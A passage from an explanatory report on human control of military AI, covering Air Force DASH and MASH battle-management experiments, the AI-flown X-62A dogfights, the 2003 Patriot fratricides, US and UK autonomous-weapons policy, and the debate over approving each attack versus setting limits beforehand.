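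DASH 3, later in 2025, required complete courses of action, meaning sequences of steps towards a commander's aim. A bomber, for example, might approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, reconnaissance and protection from air defences. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official military account, describes seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force's innovation unit, working with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

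The machines produced a course of action in less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. That second comparison is between the best machine and people's usual performance. The average for all the systems would be more useful to a buyer who can't know in advance which will do best.

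The published comparison also leaves out who judged the plans, how many they judged, and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. It doesn't explain why people produced usable plans less than half the time. Perhaps the participants found the exercise unfamiliar, or the judges applied criteria that suited software. The reported time savings also differ slightly. A drop from 19 minutes to less than one is a cut of about 95%, but Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team in charge, spoke of "up to 90%".

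More basically, the comparison omits how well people caught the machines' bad plans. It measures people and machines separately, but human control depends on what an officer does when the machine is wrong. The Royal Australian Air Force comes closer to this in a note on the experiments, reporting that AI let people deal with twice as many operational problems and generated three times as many solutions, without a loss of quality. The Air Force would have to plant unusable plans, as in the trials described earlier, to learn whether officers would notice them.

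Even a small error rate matters when a commander sees several plans. Suppose a tool shows her three, each with an independent 97% chance of being valid. The chance that at least one is unusable is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. If each plan's chance of being valid falls to 70%, that rises to about 66%. If her staff assume that anything on the screen has passed a check, she could easily pick an unusable one.

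Dividing the plan into workflow units would make it easier to check. Ordinary software can calculate whether the bomber has enough fuel, the tanker will arrive in time and two aircraft need the same airspace. People have to judge whether the target is what the plan assumes, civilians are nearby and the action serves the commander's aim. An officer who doesn't have to recalculate the fuel has more time for those questions. The Army's transparency model, with its levels for reasoning and predictions, could guide what the screen shows her.

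One officer may also be unable to approve a whole plan. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that air battle managers prepare information for space and cyber operations but have no authority to carry them out. A plan that combines a bomber with a cyberattack therefore needs separate decisions from people with the right knowledge and authority. If one of them refuses, the software should withdraw or recalculate the whole plan, because the bomber may depend on the cyberattack to disable a radar.

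Edwards was describing MASH, a two-week follow-up in 2026 that combined tools from earlier DASH events. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. The analysis was still under way, and the Air Force gave no figures.

In another DASH event, held in September, a Space Force member led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. According to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, researchers collected data on the crew's workload and concluded that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's attention. Competing companies' tools ran inside one government-owned program, which should make it easier to test them on identical problems. The Air Force plans to move successful tools to classified networks, where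 outside researchers will find it harder to check the results. Tucker (2026) adds in *Will airmen trust AI?* that using agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

### The X-62A and a stop within reach

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Its computers can make it fly like other aircraft, which made it suitable for testing AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The series ended with practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agents had learned by trial and error in simulation and were not generative AI.

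Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the AI with a switch, though DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. They had most of what they needed to use the switch effectively. They were experts in the task and could fly the aircraft themselves. Because they could see the other aircraft and feel their own manoeuvre, they could notice a problem without relying on the AI. Their job for the flight was to watch the AI, whereas the Uber driver had a video playing on her phone.

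The switch alone would not have made the flights safe. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in just over a second, too little time for a pilot to notice a wrong turn, decide and act. The team therefore also relied on preparation. It started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks only after the defensive ones had gone safely, and separation rules kept the aircraft apart.

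The flights are good evidence that a well-prepared crew can test an AI pilot safely, but they provide little information about how often the AI would fail. Even if 21 flights passed without a dangerous event, the true rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights weren't repeated trials of one system.

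Uncrewed aircraft also lack this kind of stop, because it depends on having a crew aboard. The operator sees only what the data link delivers, and an enemy can jam the link. If that happens, the aircraft needs a fallback that works without the operator, such as returning to a set area with its weapons off.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classified targets by fixed rules, using criteria such as speed, height and direction, and contained no generative AI. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

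In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery began to track it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's crew saw on their screen a missile that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

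A person approved this launch, but the crew had about one minute to decide, and nearly all their information came from the system whose classification they were supposed to check. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

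The classification rules were also too broad. They covered radar-homing missiles from all over the world, and the board wanted much tighter rules based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Experts had set the original rules in calm conditions long before the battle, but a friendly aircraft still fit them.

On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record in the war and published its findings in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic style of operation that suited a heavy missile attack. It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

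The task force counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. As with the pump monitor, false alarms matter most when real events are this rare. A classifier that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile would raise about nine false alarms. That is as many as there were real engagements, so about half its warnings would be wrong.

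The crew's position was harder than that of the reactor operator or the safety pilot because there was no obviously safe state. An unnecessary reactor shutdown wastes some product, but a Patriot crew that holds its fire may be killed if the warning is real. The best protection had to come before the decision to fire, through better identification, narrower rules and a link to units that could see the aircraft from elsewhere. Like the Therac-25's operators, the crew had a misleading display and procedures that encouraged them to proceed.

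### What US and UK policy require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous, much as Human Rights Watch did in *Losing Humanity*. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase covers decisions made before launch, so it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. A Department of Defense summary adds that a weapon must have performed suitably and reliably under realistic conditions, and that its users must follow the law of war and the applicable safety rules.

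| | What operators must understand | What they must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand and see the system's status | They need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On operator-supervised weapons, they must be able to end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs |
| UK JSP 936 | The relevant people must have a suitable understanding of the system and its output | Human control needs clearly defined means throughout the system's life |

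The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires a weapon to keep its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator before continuing. This protects people when nobody is watching, but only if the weapon can tell that it has left those limits. A jammed navigation system might report the wrong position and let the attack continue outside the intended area.

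The directive normally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is practical because such defences have existed for decades. But their operators have the least time to think, so their drills and identification tests deserve particular attention.

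The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to the ministry's development and use of AI generally, so it covers engineering tools as well as weapons. Its principles include human centricity, responsibility, understanding and reliability. In the 2022 policy that set out those principles, the ministry rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this wording means that the right amount of involvement depends on the weapon and the situation.

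US policy began to change in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year, so the 2023 requirements may not last. In April, the Pentagon had approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes people starting actions at present, and a future in which AI starts them while people monitor it.

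That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official, asked about this, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

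A military may be able to change its policy on human control without changing the weapon. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If a military later drops that step, its earlier trials will have tested the drones with an operator making the decision, so it should repeat them without that step before the new arrangement goes into service.

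### Approving each action or setting limits beforehand

Critics of current policy argue that a person who only approves a machine's choice is no safeguard. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision of the directive was a missed chance to clarify what "human judgement" means. Without a clear standard, a military could count a hurried click as judgement. The Tornado case supports the critics because the crew had formal authority over the launch but little time and no good way to detect the mistake. The approver may also take the blame for an error she had no real chance to prevent.

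Supporters of faster systems reply that approving each action is unworkable in some battles. The targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare, and rivals' progress in AI, may require fully autonomous systems. For example, if 30 drones reach a base within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to decide on each, she can deal with about 12. Rushing her would leave no time for real judgement, while giving her longer for each decision would let more drones through.

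The supporters would instead make the important decisions earlier. A commander could allow the defence to fire only at small, low-flying objects, in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, and for the next ten minutes. She would have time to consult other people and could cancel the permission at any moment. The US government also defended the flexible wording of its policy in a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, explaining that the right level of human judgement depends on the conditions in which a weapon operates.

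Limits set beforehand can be as faulty as a hurried approval. Patriot's classification rules, for example, were too broad for Iraq. Limits can also go out of date. In another of Just Security's examples, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for individual tanks in the area, some of which may never have belonged to the formation.

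The supporters have the better argument where an attack is too fast for individual decisions and the limits on the weapon are narrow enough to exclude friendly forces and civilians. An empty stretch of sea around a warship may meet that second condition for a few minutes. A city street rarely does, because no speed or height limit can distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The weapon shouldn't fire there unless a person with independent information has time to decide about each attack.

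Permission to attack should expire, like the commands to the reactor's cooling valve. For the tanks, it could expire after ten minutes or as soon as the formation breaks up, and the drones would then have to request permission again or return. A lost connection should count as a refusal. These rules will sometimes let an enemy escape, and a commander should knowingly accept that military disadvantage when she sets the limits.

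A military can also test the limits before a war by running recorded and simulated friendly flights through them, including aircraft with failed transponders. By the formula used earlier for statistical gates, about 123,000 such flights without a wrong engagement would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 41,000. That bound would still allow one friendly aircraft to be shot down in a war with as many flights as the 2003 invasion.
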